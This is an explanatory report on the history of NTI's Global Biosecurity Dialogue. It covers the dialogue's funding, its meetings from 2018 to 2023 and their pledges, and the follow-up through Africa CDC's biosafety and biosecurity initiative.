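# The origins and history of NTI's Global Biosecurity Dialogue

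## Why did NTI start the dialogue, and who paid for it?

The Global Biosecurity Dialogue is a series of international meetings about preventing the accidental or deliberate release of dangerous pathogens. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit in Washington, launched it in London in June 2018. NTI wanted officials from governments and regional bodies to commit to specific steps at home, and someone to check later whether they had taken them. NTI's Global Biological Policy and Programs team (NTI | bio) convenes the meetings. Most public information about the dialogue comes from NTI.

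Biosafety guards against accidental infection or release, chiefly in laboratories, for example when a technician could catch a disease from a culture. Biosecurity guards against the theft, misuse or deliberate release of dangerous biological agents and knowledge, for example when a technician could steal a culture. Many precautions serve both purposes, so governments usually handle the two together.

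Former US senator Sam Nunn and the philanthropist Ted Turner founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in 2001 to reduce the risk from weapons of mass destruction. Despite its name, the organisation has worked on biology from the start. NTI says its earlier projects included disease surveillance networks in the Middle East, Southern Africa and Southeast Asia, and an emergency outbreak fund at the World Health Organization (WHO). It also sponsored a 2004 National Academies report on biotechnology and terrorism, which it credits with changing how the US government oversees research that could be used for both peaceful and harmful purposes.

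### The partnerships already in place

NTI placed the dialogue between two existing partnerships, the Global Health Security Agenda and the Global Partnership.

The Global Health Security Agenda (GHSA), launched in February 2014, is a voluntary partnership of governments and organisations that aims to improve how countries prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. It began with 14 members and, by GHSA's own count, now has more than 70, including nongovernmental groups and companies. Its founders were reacting to a failure of the International Health Regulations, the WHO rules that oblige countries to prepare for outbreaks. At least 80% of countries had missed the 2012 deadline for complying with them, according to NTI's 2017 essay *Biosecurity Imperative*, and there was no agreed way to measure how far behind any country was.

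GHSA members do their technical work in groups called action packages. Action Package Prevent-3 (APP3) covers biosafety and biosecurity. According to GHSA's *Biosecurity and Biosafety*, APP3's job is to promote the agreed targets, track progress towards them, and connect donors with countries that need help.

The scores come from the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), a voluntary outside assessment of a country's health security, run with the WHO, that includes a biosafety and biosecurity score. GHSA tried out an early version in six countries before the WHO adopted the method worldwide. Devex's *The future of the Global Health Security Agenda* explains that countries are encouraged to follow the assessment with a costed national action plan for filling the gaps.

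The G8 countries started the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction as a security initiative at their 2002 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, after the September 11 attacks. At first it dealt with weapons and materials left over in the former Soviet Union, but it now has 31 members and works worldwide. It works mainly by matching members that have money or expertise with states and groups whose projects need them. In 2024, 18 member states helped carry out 424 projects in 159 countries, according to Arms Control Today's *Canada Announces Global Partnership Goals* (2025).

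The GHSA's condition in 2026 is the hardest of these bodies' to judge. Officially, it is midway through its third phase, which runs from January 2024 to the end of 2028. Members agreed to this phase at a ministerial meeting in 2022, in what HHS's *Global Health Security Agenda* calls the New Seoul Declaration. The GHSA aims for more than 100 countries to reach "demonstrated capacity" in at least five technical areas by 2028, and it counted 58 such countries in 2023.

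Visible activity has declined since then. The agenda for GHSA's June 2025 steering group meeting, chaired by Ethiopia, included "Re-energizing GHSA 2028". APP3 scheduled a monthly working committee meeting for August 2025, but by July 2026 GHSA's *Calendar of Events* listed no upcoming events. GHSA's *2023 Action Plan* (2023) listed the United States and the GHSA Consortium (GHSAC), a group of nongovernmental members, as APP3's chairs, but in 2026 APP3's entry for chairs read "GHSAC, Country TBD". Members may still be meeting without the website being updated, and GHSA has not announced a closure.

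The United States, long the GHSA's main backer, has meanwhile changed its global health policy. KFF's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* (2025), which the health policy organisation updated in August 2026, describes the end of the aid agency USAID, the US exit from the WHO in January 2026 and the withdrawal of the 2024 US global health security strategy. Congress still appropriated $1.1 billion for bilateral health security work in fiscal 2026, and the money increasingly goes through agreements between the US and individual countries.

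### What NTI thought was missing

In 2017, the GHSA's first five-year term was ending, and NTI was one of more than 100 organisations pressing for an extension. In an essay from that campaign, NTI warmly praised the GHSA but criticised its handling of biosecurity.

NTI's first complaint was that many health experts, "often from developed countries", remained wary of treating biosecurity as a core part of public health, even though experts in East Africa, the Middle East, and South and Southeast Asia had raised concerns about bioterrorism. The International Health Regulations contained no specific biosecurity measures. GHSA members had since agreed on some. They urged countries, for example, to consolidate their collections of especially dangerous pathogens and to use diagnostic tests that do not require growing the organism. Both steps reduce the number of dangerous samples that could be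 stolen or spilled.

Security officials were also absent. NTI wrote that much remained to be done "to regularly bring security experts to the GHSA table" and to link the GHSA with bodies that already had biosecurity expertise, such as the Global Partnership. NTI could point to the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16. Storing and transporting samples securely had been a continuing problem during and after the epidemic, and a health ministry could hardly solve it alone.

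Another concern was follow-up on countries' promises. According to NTI's *Tracking Country Commitments Key to Maintaining Momentum on Global Health Security*, Elizabeth Cameron, who had come to NTI from the White House, told a Georgetown University seminar that universities and nongovernmental groups should vigorously track what countries had promised. NTI later wrote in its description of the dialogue that even where countries had made biosecurity commitments, "few mechanisms are available to track or account for them."

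On 15 August 2018, two months after the first meeting, NTI presented figures on gaps in countries' biosecurity at a side event in Geneva. NTI's *Global Biosecurity Dialogue* (2018), the slides from that event, reports that of 62 countries assessed, 3% (about two) had sustainable biosecurity and biosafety capability and 70% (about 43) had little or none. The remaining 17 or so were in between.

JEE assessors score each indicator from 1 to 5, for no capacity, limited, developed, demonstrated and sustainable capacity. Two indicators concern biosafety and biosecurity. One covers whether the country has a government-wide system for its human, animal and agricultural facilities, and the other covers training and practice. NTI coloured its top group green and its bottom group red, without stating which scores went into each. The WHO's colour scheme uses green for 4 and 5 and red only for 1, whereas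 "little to no capability" sounds like 1 and 2 together. The countries also volunteered to be assessed, so they are not a random sample of the world. Even allowing generously for both points, a large majority of the assessed countries scored badly.

In Geneva, NTI concluded that biosecurity had too little money and priority within global health security, that countries were not using common, measurable goals, and that there was too little collective action, so "a catalyst is required". According to the slides, NTI also wanted more biosecurity experts among the JEE's assessors, and it wanted donors present while a country was still writing its action plan, to shorten the wait between a bad score and funding to fix the problem.

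*Southeast Asia Strategic Multilateral Dialogue on Biosecurity* (Cicero, Meyer et al., 2019), which came out of a dialogue that predates NTI's, says that meaningful metrics for success in preventing a major biological event are virtually impossible to create, and that this makes funding harder to defend. When prevention works, nothing happens, so a finance ministry may conclude that it can spend less. JEE scores instead measure whether a country has the laws, training and systems that ought to reduce the risk. Donors can fund improvements in these scores and officials can commit to them, but the scores don't show how much safer a country is at 3 than at 2.

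### A program from 2017, a dialogue from 2018

NTI rebuilt its biosecurity program in 2017, the year before the dialogue began, and the two are easy to confuse because they involved some of the same people and money. Cameron arrived in March 2017. She had worked on the GHSA as senior director for global health security and biodefense on the National Security Council staff, so NTI's criticisms of it came partly from someone with inside experience. Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, became NTI's chief executive in June. In October the Open Philanthropy Project, a US grantmaker, awarded the biosecurity program $6 million over three years. NTI announced the grant in January 2018, together with Cameron's promotion to vice president.

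The funder's account of that grant does not mention the dialogue. Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Biosecurity Program Support* lists biosecurity work in China, international norms for dual-use research and a project on new ideas in disease surveillance. The budget was about $2.1 million for staff, $2.65 million for direct project costs, $500,000 for overhead and $750,000 for ideas that might come up during the grant. The dialogue could have been one of those ideas, but Open Philanthropy does not identify them. NTI's own announcement lists, among the uses of the grant, advocacy for "measurable biosecurity commitments as an integral component" of the GHSA. That is the dialogue's purpose, but the announcement does not name the dialogue or mention a meeting.

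The earliest dated agreement that clearly fits the dialogue is a Canadian one, from February 2018.

### The funders

In its notice of the London meeting, NTI thanks two funders, Global Affairs Canada (the country's foreign ministry) and the Open Philanthropy Project (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025). The Canadian money came from the ministry's Weapons Threat Reduction Program, through which Canada contributes to the Global Partnership.

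Canada lists its funding in a government database of grants and contributions. The first agreement, Global Affairs Canada's *Development of tools and commitments to strengthen global biological security*, ran from 14 February 2018 to 30 April 2021 and totalled C$1,294,913.60. It was initially worth C$370,000, and the ministry added C$824,000 in January 2019, seven months after the London meeting. Those two sums fall about C$101,000 short of the total, and the entry does not account for the difference. The ministry's description doesn't name the dialogue, but the stated aims match it closely: identify gaps in national biosecurity, elicit new commitments and build collaboration across borders.

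Under the second agreement, Global Affairs Canada's *Enabling Actions Toward Measurable Improvement in Global Biological Security*, Canada explicitly paid NTI to plan and hold three Global Biosecurity Dialogue meetings, build a website and portal for the dialogue, and hold separate meetings for its workstreams, the three standing themes NTI uses to divide the work. The agreement ran from October 2021 to March 2024 and totaled C$1,245,426.44, after a reduction in its last month.

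Together the two agreements are worth about C$2.54 million. Global Affairs Canada's *Evaluation of the Weapons Threat Reduction Program (WTRP), 2018-19 to 2023-24* (2025) puts the program's spending on biological security at C$237 million across 114 projects, so NTI received roughly 1% of it. The evaluation, conducted by an outside consulting firm, found that the program as a whole was achieving its nearer-term aims, such as awareness and skills, and added that the absence of harm is difficult to prove. It did not provide an independent verdict on the dialogue itself.

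Open Philanthropy's share is harder to determine, because it mostly funded NTI's biosecurity program as a whole and let NTI decide how to divide the money. It followed the October 2017 award with a grant in July 2018, when NTI was developing its Global Health Security Index, a public ranking of countries' preparedness. It then gave $1,904,942 over three years for work on catastrophic biological risks. Good Ventures' *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Projects to Reduce Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, from the foundation that supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money, dates that award to November 2018. It lists "international dialogues" among the award's purposes, but these were about state biological threats and other catastrophic risks, and it does not mention the Global Biosecurity Dialogue.

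Open Philanthropy recommended the next and largest award, $8 million over three years for the program in general, in February 2020. That May, it added $500,000 for work on COVID-19. In December 2021 it recommended $1.25 million over two years, again for catastrophic risks, and in 2023 it recommended $7,831,500 over three years for purposes that included gene synthesis safeguards and the regime against biological weapons. The awards from 2017 to 2023, excluding the July 2018 grant, add up to about $25.5 million. All of it was program support. Some presumably paid for staff who worked on the dialogue, but neither the total nor any single grant was the dialogue's budget.

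Jaime Yassif worked first for the funder and then for NTI. As Open Philanthropy's program officer for biosecurity, she investigated the October 2017 grant, meeting NTI's leaders, reviewing the proposed budget and commenting on the project plans. In 2018 she joined NTI as a senior fellow to carry out projects under the November 2018 grant, which Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy had investigated. NTI announced the grant and the appointment together. Yassif later became vice president of NTI | bio, the post that Cameron had held. Open Philanthropy called NTI one of the most effective nongovernmental organisations in its field in its 2017 write-up, which NTI staff reviewed before publication. The write-up is better evidence of why the funder gave the money than of how good the program was.

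### The Dutch chair and a regional forerunner

As a private organisation, NTI could invite officials to a meeting but had no standing to set their governments' priorities. It launched the dialogue in coordination with the Dutch government, which chaired APP3 in 2018–19. NTI does not list the Dutch among the funders, so their contribution seems to have been a route into the GHSA's official work. The link outlasted the Dutch term as chair. In 2026, GHSA's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Action Package Prevent-3 (APP3)* still listed objectives for the group that included tracking countries' progress by collaborating with NTI on the dialogue and using the dialogue's recommendations when matching donors to recipients.

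The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security brought health and security people together over biosecurity before NTI did. It convened the Southeast Asian dialogue that Cicero and colleagues describe, which began in 2014. By 2019 the dialogue had participants from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, the Philippines and the United States, with at most five from each country. They were current and former senior officials and outside experts. The meetings were Track II, meaning that participants spoke informally and did not represent their governments, so that they could be candid about weaknesses they would have had to defend in an official session.

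Some of what participants told one another supports NTI's diagnosis. When Thailand's health ministry proposed a large investment in domestic flu vaccine production in 2006, it met resistance because the world already had vaccine factories. The defence ministry backed the plan after health officials explained how a global vaccine shortage during a pandemic would affect national security.

The Southeast Asian group could pass messages to ministers and regional bodies, but its format gave no one the authority to make commitments, and it had no system for tracking progress. NTI's dialogue brought together senior officials from ministries of foreign affairs, health, defence and agriculture across many regions. NTI asked them for actions that it could list and follow up, and planned to take the results to the GHSA and the Global Partnership, whose members included the donors.

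The wider format had a drawback, because officials who may have to answer for a pledge have reason to speak less freely about problems at home. Small regional groups also build a kind of trust that a large meeting once or twice a year may not. In 2005 a case of H5N1 bird flu crossed from Laos into Thailand, which is in a different WHO region. A Thai participant recalled that coordination through the WHO was difficult, and the responders relied on people they already knew through a Mekong surveillance network.

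## Who took part, and when and where did they meet?

More than 60 people attended the first meeting in London in June 2018. According to NTI, they were government officials, experts, civil society leaders and representatives of international organisations, from foreign affairs, public health, defence, agriculture and law enforcement. They agreed that the dialogue would be "a forum for enabling action". It would work with regional experts to identify the obstacles holding countries back, then choose, rank and track steps to overcome them.

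In Geneva that August, NTI explained its plans for three workstreams. In the policy frameworks workstream, participants would work out measurable steps towards passing biosecurity laws, win over parliamentarians and funders, and give defence ministries a formal place in forums such as the GHSA. The capability development workstream would cover regional resource centres, better-trained JEE evaluators, and estimates of the time and money a country would need to bring its workforce up to standard. The workstream on emerging biological risks would include dangers from new technology.

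NTI proposed to convene the dialogue once or twice a year, with each session covering one or more of the workstreams. In the summer of 2018, it planned to recruit volunteer "champions" and agree on new actions with the London participants. It would then send recommendations to the GHSA and the Global Partnership by autumn. It hoped to announce planned actions at the Global Partnership's working group in October and the GHSA's ministerial meeting in November. NTI lists the GHSA gathering in Bali among its events on an older version of its project page, but does not state whether it announced anything there.

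The recommendations are in a shorter set of slides. NTI wanted countries to write biosecurity milestones into their national action plans and review them every year. Regional and international organisations would offer incentives for meeting annual goals, and donors in the Global Partnership "could consider highlighting" the countries that did so and supporting those with a specific plan. The dialogue, APP3 and the Global Partnership's working group would together develop ways to help. A country that missed its milestones would lose only some recognition and perhaps a better chance of funding, both of which would come from other bodies.

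### The meetings

NTI has announced five full meetings and two smaller online gatherings. The attendance figures below come from NTI, except for one from the African Union.

| Date | Place | Host | Attendance | Format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2018 | London | NTI, in coordination with the Dutch government | More than 60 | First dialogue, in person |
| 7–9 May 2019 | Addis Ababa | African Union and Africa CDC | More than 80 (nearly 100 by the host's count) | Second dialogue, in person |
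| February 2021 | Online | NTI | More than 170 | Third dialogue |
| 13, 14 and 16 September 2021 | Online | NTI | 100 | Progress review |
| 10–12 January 2022 | Online | NTI | More than 90 | Fourth dialogue |
| 7–9 November 2022 | Cape Town | NTI | About 50 | Fifth dialogue, in person |
| 28 February–7 March 2023 | Online | NTI | More than 50 | Workstream meetings |

The Addis Ababa meeting has the best outside confirmation because its host, the African Union, published its own account. The African Union held the meeting with its public health agency, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC). NTI (2019) counted more than 80 senior officials from 43 countries, international organisations and nongovernmental groups. The African Union's *Social Affairs Commissioner Launches Africa CDC Initiative to Protect Africa* (2019) reports nearly 100 government representatives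 and experts at the opening ceremony, which took place at the headquarters of the African Union Commission. Both counts could be right, since an opening ceremony often draws guests who don't stay for the working sessions.

The sources also differ slightly on the dates. The African Union's release, dated 8 May, quotes its commissioner speaking "today, at the opening", but NTI says the meeting started on 7 May. Perhaps the first day was preparatory. The release still confirms the place, the host, the rough size of the meeting and NTI's role as convener.

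In Addis Ababa, countries could brief one another on their progress and the barriers they had faced. NTI noted that fewer than 11% of the 77 countries assessed by then (at most eight) had demonstrated the biosafety and biosecurity capabilities that the WHO requires. NTI had reported 3% in Geneva, but that figure was for "sustainable" capability, a higher score, so the difference probably doesn't reflect a quick improvement. Africa CDC stayed another day, 10 May, to hold a stakeholder meeting about its own regional initiative.

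The online dialogue of February 2021 was by far the largest. NTI's *First Virtual Global Biosecurity Dialogue Yields Important Pledges to Strengthen Biosecurity* (2021) reports more than 170 participants from nearly 40 countries, about twice as many people as in Addis Ababa but from slightly fewer countries. The average was about four people per country instead of two, though both figures are rough because some participants represented international bodies. Going online seems to have let the same sort of countries send more people, but it did not widen the dialogue's geographical reach.

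NTI held a three-day online progress review that September. It said participants heard about regional efforts, including those of Africa CDC and the Caribbean Public Health Agency. NTI thanked only Open Philanthropy for funding the review, but thanked both Open Philanthropy and Canada for funding the other online meetings. The review took place after Canada's first agreement with NTI had ended and before its second began.

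About 90 people attended the fourth dialogue in January 2022, which dealt with biosecurity during the COVID-19 pandemic and what countries needed afterwards. NTI (2022) listed the private sector among the participants, which its earlier notices had not done, and promised working groups that would continue through the year. The fifth dialogue, in Cape Town that November, was the first in-person meeting since Addis Ababa. It was also the smallest full meeting, with about 50 people, and NTI does not mention a local host.

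The workstream meetings of early 2023 followed up on the Cape Town meeting. Over eight days, participants heard nine presentations across the three workstreams and began drafting what NTI calls coordinated policy "asks", which they could use to press for change.

### Who is on record

NTI mentions participants from ministries of foreign affairs, health, defence and agriculture, but no full participant list appears to be public. NTI's notices give the number of countries but don't name them. The dialogue's web portal, which is for people involved in its activities, may have a list.

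The few participants on record are from NTI and the African Union. NTI's photographs from London show Sam Nunn, its co-chairman, and Elizabeth (Beth) Cameron, who then ran NTI | bio. In Addis Ababa, Amira Elfadil Mohammed Elfadil, the African Union's commissioner for social affairs, spoke at the opening, and the African Union also quotes Cameron and John Nkengasong, then the director of Africa CDC. Elfadil was presumably in London too, since NTI credits her with launching a commitment there. Hayley Severance, NTI | bio's deputy vice president, spoke for the organisers in 2023. NTI shared a background paper by Ernesto Gozzer and Simo Nikkari with its London notice but did not say whether either attended.

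None of these people worked for a national ministry, which matters because NTI designed the dialogue to get commitments from governments. Without names or a list of countries, outsiders can't tell which governments sent someone able to make commitments, or whether the same officials came back the next year to report.

NTI's descriptions of the participants also changed. In 2019 it referred to "senior officials from 43 countries". From September 2021 it usually referred to "biosecurity experts and professionals" from governments, civil society and other organisations, and it gave no country totals after February 2021. The change may only reflect loose wording, or the share of government officials may have fallen. The published figures are not enough to tell which.

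### The promised rhythm and the actual one

The dialogue met in full five times from 2018 to 2022, an average of once a year, which was the lower end of what NTI had proposed. The Addis Ababa meeting came 11 months after London, but the third dialogue did not follow for another 21 months, leaving 2020 without a full meeting. NTI gave no reason for the gap in its notices. The pandemic is the obvious explanation, since many of the people NTI wanted to attend came from health ministries, and in 2021 NTI praised participants for contributing "amid the ongoing demands of the COVID-19 pandemic response".

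The fourth dialogue was delayed twice. In February 2021, NTI planned to reconvene the dialogue that autumn, but in September it held the progress review instead and promised a full meeting for December. The fourth dialogue opened on 10 January 2022. NTI announced the fifth for late 2022 and held it in November.

If the review and the workstream meetings count as sessions, NTI held two in 2021 and two in 2022, the upper end of its plan. But the smaller gatherings had a narrower purpose. The September review, for instance, looked at actions participants had already taken, and NTI left the choice of future actions to the full meeting.

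### After March 2023

At the end of the workstream meetings, NTI said that the workstreams and their working groups would keep meeting through 2023, before a full dialogue "late in the year". There appears to be no public report of that dialogue or any later one. The most recent dialogue event on NTI's current project page, *Biosecurity Dialogues*, is still the set of workstream meetings, so the public record of the series stops in March 2023.

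The late 2023 meeting probably did not take place, at least not as planned. NTI published a notice for all seven earlier gatherings, including the small online ones, so it would be odd for it to hold a full meeting without publishing one. Officials could still have met without publicity. The series has not necessarily ended, since NTI has not announced a closure and still describes the dialogue as a "flagship initiative".

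Canada's funding is weak evidence for that. Its second agreement was meant to pay for three dialogue meetings. Two are on record, in January and November 2022, and a meeting in late 2023 would have been the third. A cancelled meeting could explain the late cut in the agreement's value, but so could ordinary underspending, such as savings on flights and hotels for the January 2022 meeting, which was online.

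By 2025 NTI | bio was publicising other work. *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* (Tessa and Anemone, 2025), a newsletter of news from groups working on catastrophic biological risks, carried an entry from NTI | bio. The entry covered a report on transparency in bioscience, an event on Capitol Hill with Senator Todd Young, a statement from the AIxBio Global Forum (NTI's separate forum on biological risks from AI) and a technical standard for describing how someone designed a DNA or protein sequence. It did not mention the dialogue. Organisations send such newsletters their latest news, so the omission shows only that NTI had no recent dialogue meeting it wanted to publicise. The same issue advertised for a new vice president to lead NTI | bio and its team of nine. Cameron, who had launched the dialogue, was by then one of the leaders of Brown University's Pandemic Center.

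### From one dialogue to several

NTI's older page covered only the Global Biosecurity Dialogue, which NTI described as a way "to elicit and track specific actions to advance global biosecurity". The current page, titled "Biosecurity Dialogues", also covers regional work in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and dialogues between pairs of countries.

The stated aims have also changed. NTI now wants to "identify and promote" actions "in key countries and regions". The aims on the page no longer include tracking, which was central to the case for the dialogue in 2018, or emphasize "measurable" actions. NTI may still track pledges privately.

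The two-country work that NTI singles out is an informal Track II dialogue between US and Chinese experts, which it runs with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA). NTI (2024) reports that the two organisations held an online meeting on 2 April 2024, where the experts spent part of their time defining key terms. Dai Huaicheng, CACDA's secretary general, and Jaime Yassif, then the head of NTI | bio, spoke at the meeting.

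Dai and Yassif co-chaired another online round on 14 and 15 January 2025. According to NTI (2025), the experts discussed how each country oversees research that could be misused, and how to spread good practice in DNA synthesis screening, in which companies check custom DNA orders for dangerous sequences. They also discussed safeguards for AI in the life sciences and training for younger biosecurity specialists. NTI and CACDA hoped to meet in person in Beijing in the second half of the year, and NTI reports that they did so in November.

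That meeting led to NTI and CACDA's *NTI CACDA Joint Statement 2026* (2026), published that February. Their first request is that the international community make it a shared priority to stop non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, from misusing modern bioscience and biotechnology. The US-China dialogue has had at least three publicly reported rounds since the last recorded meeting of the global dialogue. It involves experts from two countries, while the global dialogue involves officials from dozens, and the joint statement commits neither government to anything.

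## What did participants promise, and what came of it?

NTI designed the dialogue so that participants would identify a gap in biosecurity, and a government or regional body would volunteer publicly to take a step to address it. Everyone would review progress at the next meeting. NTI's August 2018 slides showed this as a sequence ending with tracking over time. Volunteers would feel pressure to act because they would face the same officials and donors a year later and would not want to have nothing to report.

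In London, NTI challenged participants to find new steps that they could announce that November in Bali, Indonesia, at the GHSA's ministerial meeting.

### The Bali announcements

On 5 November 2018, NTI and the Netherlands hosted a side event at the ministerial for more than 90 officials and experts. NTI's *Taking Action to Advance Biosecurity and Biosafety Globally* (2018) lists seven announcements.

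| Who | Announced step | How specific |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ukraine | Consolidate its dangerous agents, among other steps | A definite action, no date |
| Africa CDC | Build biosecurity into its network of regional centres | Partner (NTI) and year (2019) |
| South Africa's National Institute for Communicable Diseases | Work with southern African countries to put biosecurity milestones into their national action plans | A clear product, no date |
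| US Department of Defense | Link its Biological Threat Reduction Program with Australia's Indo-Pacific Centre for Health Security | Two named partners, no project |
| Australia | Training and regional approaches | Topics only |
| Canada | Support regional approaches in Southeast Asia and Africa | Regions, no sum |
| Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) | Affirm that biosecurity is vital to its health planning | No action |

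An outsider could check the first four, at least in part. For example, consolidating agents means keeping them in fewer places, so an inspector could count the sites before and after. The other three would be hard to break. In NTI's account, no promise included a sum of money or a target JEE score, and only Africa CDC gave a year. Canada's announcement was also partly about things it had already done.

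Officials from Finland, the Netherlands, Mali, the World Bank and the WHO then discussed how countries could pay for the biosecurity milestones in their action plans. The World Bank and WHO representatives stressed that the money should come from national budgets.

Two of the seven announcements have documented follow-up. Africa CDC held its first regional workshops in 2019, and the South African institute helped run the one in Johannesburg, where participants linked their proposals to national action planning. NTI did not report in its later notices whether Ukraine consolidated its biological agents or what the American and Australian programs did together.

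### The later pledges

At the Addis Ababa meeting in May 2019, participants developed four proposals on policy, national capability and emerging risks. NTI gave the number in its notice but did not describe each proposal.

The pledges of February 2021 are much better documented. NTI (2021) lists eight proposed actions and twelve pledges from the closing session, with a named contact for each pledge. Six pledges concerned capability, and most of them supported two ideas. One was an "Action Accelerator Vehicle", a team of regional experts who would help countries carry out what their regional bodies had promised. The other was an "Exemplary Laboratory". Its backers would equip a laboratory to store, inventory and control its samples properly, using equipment suited to its existing buildings, and would plan how to keep it going. They wanted to show that "developed" capacity, a JEE score of 3,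 could be achieved locally. A working group for southern Africa offered to pilot both ideas, and the Caribbean Public Health Agency offered to set up its own team of experts.

Three more pledges concerned policy. Africa CDC reaffirmed that it would write a model legal framework for African countries, with help from the Global Partnership. APP3's members would help argue for spending on biosecurity, and NTI and the Pandemic Action Network would campaign for a global health security fund. The remaining three pledges dealt with new technology, including screening DNA orders.

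NTI had founded the dialogue to get governments to commit, but no national government made any of the twelve pledges of 2021 in its own name. In Bali, five of the seven announcements had come from national governments or their agencies. The 2021 pledges came from regional agencies, international partnerships, professional associations and nongovernmental groups, and NTI was a party to four of them. Staff of national health institutes in Argentina, Peru and Pakistan appear as contacts for joint projects, not for commitments by their governments.

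The list names some national officials whom NTI's news notices do not. Georgia Lagoudas of the US State Department commented on DNA screening, and David Elliott of the UK Ministry of Defence was a contact for the help with the African legal framework.

The seven steps of January 2022 were looser, because NTI set no deadlines and named nobody as responsible for any of them. According to NTI, participants would identify indicators of whether countries were financing biosecurity adequately, develop measures of results, and contribute to regional data platforms, starting in Africa, for holding leaders accountable. They would also write "Action Guides" for people campaigning on biosecurity, publicise a competition for ideas on keeping laboratories running, document what regional networks do well, and involve companies and philanthropists in managing emerging risks.

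Some of the steps were not new. In February 2021, participants had proposed common regional metrics for measuring progress and ways for laboratory staff to report incidents without being punished. In January 2022, more than three years after the London meeting, they still listed both as things to develop.

In Cape Town in November 2022, participants focused on deliberate events. NTI (2022) reports that they resolved to take further actions "in 2023 and beyond", and NTI promised to work with its partners to advance them.

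### What NTI tracked in public

The September 2021 progress review seems to be NTI's only published assessment of the pledges. NTI wrote that "considerable progress was made" since February. Besides the regional work, it mentioned new tools for reducing biotechnology risks and efforts to win over parliamentarians. It did not report on each of the twelve pledges, although the February list gave a contact for each. No pledge-by-pledge account appears to be public for any of the meetings.

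Outsiders can check the results of some pledges. Africa CDC produced the legal framework it had promised. A global Pandemic Fund now exists, but NTI and the Pandemic Action Network had promised only to campaign for such a fund, so its existence doesn't show how much their campaigning mattered.

### Africa CDC's initiative

The best-documented result of the dialogue is Africa CDC's Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative. NTI's notice of the Addis Ababa meeting says the initiative was launched in London in 2018. But according to an African Union release dated 8 May 2019, Amira Elfadil announced it that day in Addis Ababa, and NTI's later notices also give Addis Ababa as the place of the launch. The release quotes Elizabeth Cameron of NTI as saying that the London meeting "led to the commitment by Africa CDC", so Africa CDC made the promise in London and kept it eleven months later.

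Africa CDC began by asking countries what they lacked. More than 50 experts from southern Africa met in Johannesburg on 24–26 June 2019 and agreed on steps towards better laws, training and laboratories. NTI, which helped to organise the workshop, reports that Africa CDC's regional centre for southern Africa committed to tracking progress towards the JEE targets. In Libreville, Gabon, that October, more than 40 experts from nine central African countries agreed to nominate people to help draft the legal framework. NTI says the regional centre for central Africa pledged to adapt existing training courses for the region.

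These consultations and others led to a five-year plan for 2021–2025, Africa CDC's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative 2021*. It had six priorities:

- more staff at Africa CDC itself
- technical working groups for the continent and each of its five regions
- a legal framework endorsed by the African Union
- certification for institutions that handle especially dangerous agents
- training and certification for specialists
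- support for national laboratories and public health institutes

The legal framework is a template covering seven areas, including a lead agency, laboratory requirements, and rules for moving and storing dangerous agents. It has no force in a country until that country compares its own laws with the template and amends them to fill any gaps.

Africa CDC estimated that the plan would cost about $18.4 million and had no funding for about $17.7 million of it, or 96%. The largest item, $8.4 million for national laboratories and institutes, was entirely unfunded. Two people at Africa CDC worked on the initiative full time.

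Africa CDC reviewed the results in 2025 with the African Society for Laboratory Medicine (ASLM), including at a meeting in Addis Ababa that May. Africa CDC's *End-Term Evaluation of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention* draws on surveys, interviews and focus groups with 297 respondents from 53 of the African Union's 55 member states. The evaluation is independent of NTI, but staff of Africa CDC and ASLM reviewed the draft findings, so it is not independent of the initiative.

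According to the evaluation, all five of the initiative's regional working groups were operating and had held a total of 100 meetings. African heads of state had adopted the legal framework. The training program had certified 315 professionals at its first level, and 45 had begun the second.

Progress was slower where countries had to change their own laws and institutions. Only four institutions had gained certification for handling dangerous agents. Seven countries had drawn up roadmaps for the legal framework and trained people to draft the laws, but adoption was at an early stage, in countries such as Zimbabwe and Botswana. *Africa CDC Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative* (Masuku, 2025), slides by the Africa CDC official in charge of the work, lists adoption as "done" in seven countries. That probably overstates progress, because the same slides list adoption into national law as lagging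 behind other areas.

Staffing at Africa CDC reached only 40% of the target. The plan had called for at least five dedicated staff, so unless the target changed, 40% means two people, the same number as in 2021. The evaluators also found that countries often failed to give trained people a lasting place in their systems, and that the initiative's dependence on donors threatened its future. They list limited monitoring and reporting systems as another obstacle. The dialogue's participants had wanted regional networks to build such systems.

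Africa CDC has since started a second phase. *Africa CDC Unveils New Biosafety and Biosecurity Strategy to Strengthen Health Security* (Ngailo, 2026) reports that more than 650 professionals have been trained and certified since 2022, about twice the evaluation's figure. The program may have grown quickly in a year, or the two counts may include different courses. Talkmore Maruta, who was Africa CDC's contact for three of the 2021 pledges and now works at ASLM, said at the launch of the new strategy that the real measure is whether countries can use these capacities against biological threats.

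### Has capacity improved?

NTI's worldwide figures don't show what came of the participants' promises, because the threshold changed between years. In 2018, 3% of 62 countries met the threshold of "sustainable" capability. In 2019, under 11% of 77 countries met the lower "demonstrated" level.

The group of assessed countries had also changed. If five of the 15 newly assessed countries had good scores, the overall share would have risen without any improvement among the original 62. NTI's 2019 notice gives no figure comparable to the 70% with little or no capability that NTI repeated in Bali. The GHSA's count of 58 countries with demonstrated capacity in 2023 doesn't show whether biosecurity improved either, because a country could qualify through five technical areas unrelated to biosecurity.

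A newer measure, the Africa Health Security (AHS) Index, scores 54 African countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Researchers collected the data between June 2025 and January 2026 and adjusted the 2019 and 2021 scores for comparison. According to the AHS Index's *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026), the overall average rose from 32.4 in 2021 to 41.5, but the averages for biosecurity and biosafety were only 14.9 and 18.2.

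Those low averages include some gains. The number of countries with an agency responsible for biosafety rose from one in 2021 to 12 in 2026. The number with some form of biosecurity training rose from 14 to 21, though most programs are neither standardised nor mandatory. Nine more countries passed rules for transporting infectious substances safely. South Africa's biosecurity score rose from 6 to 54, which by itself would add almost a point to a simple average of 54 countries.

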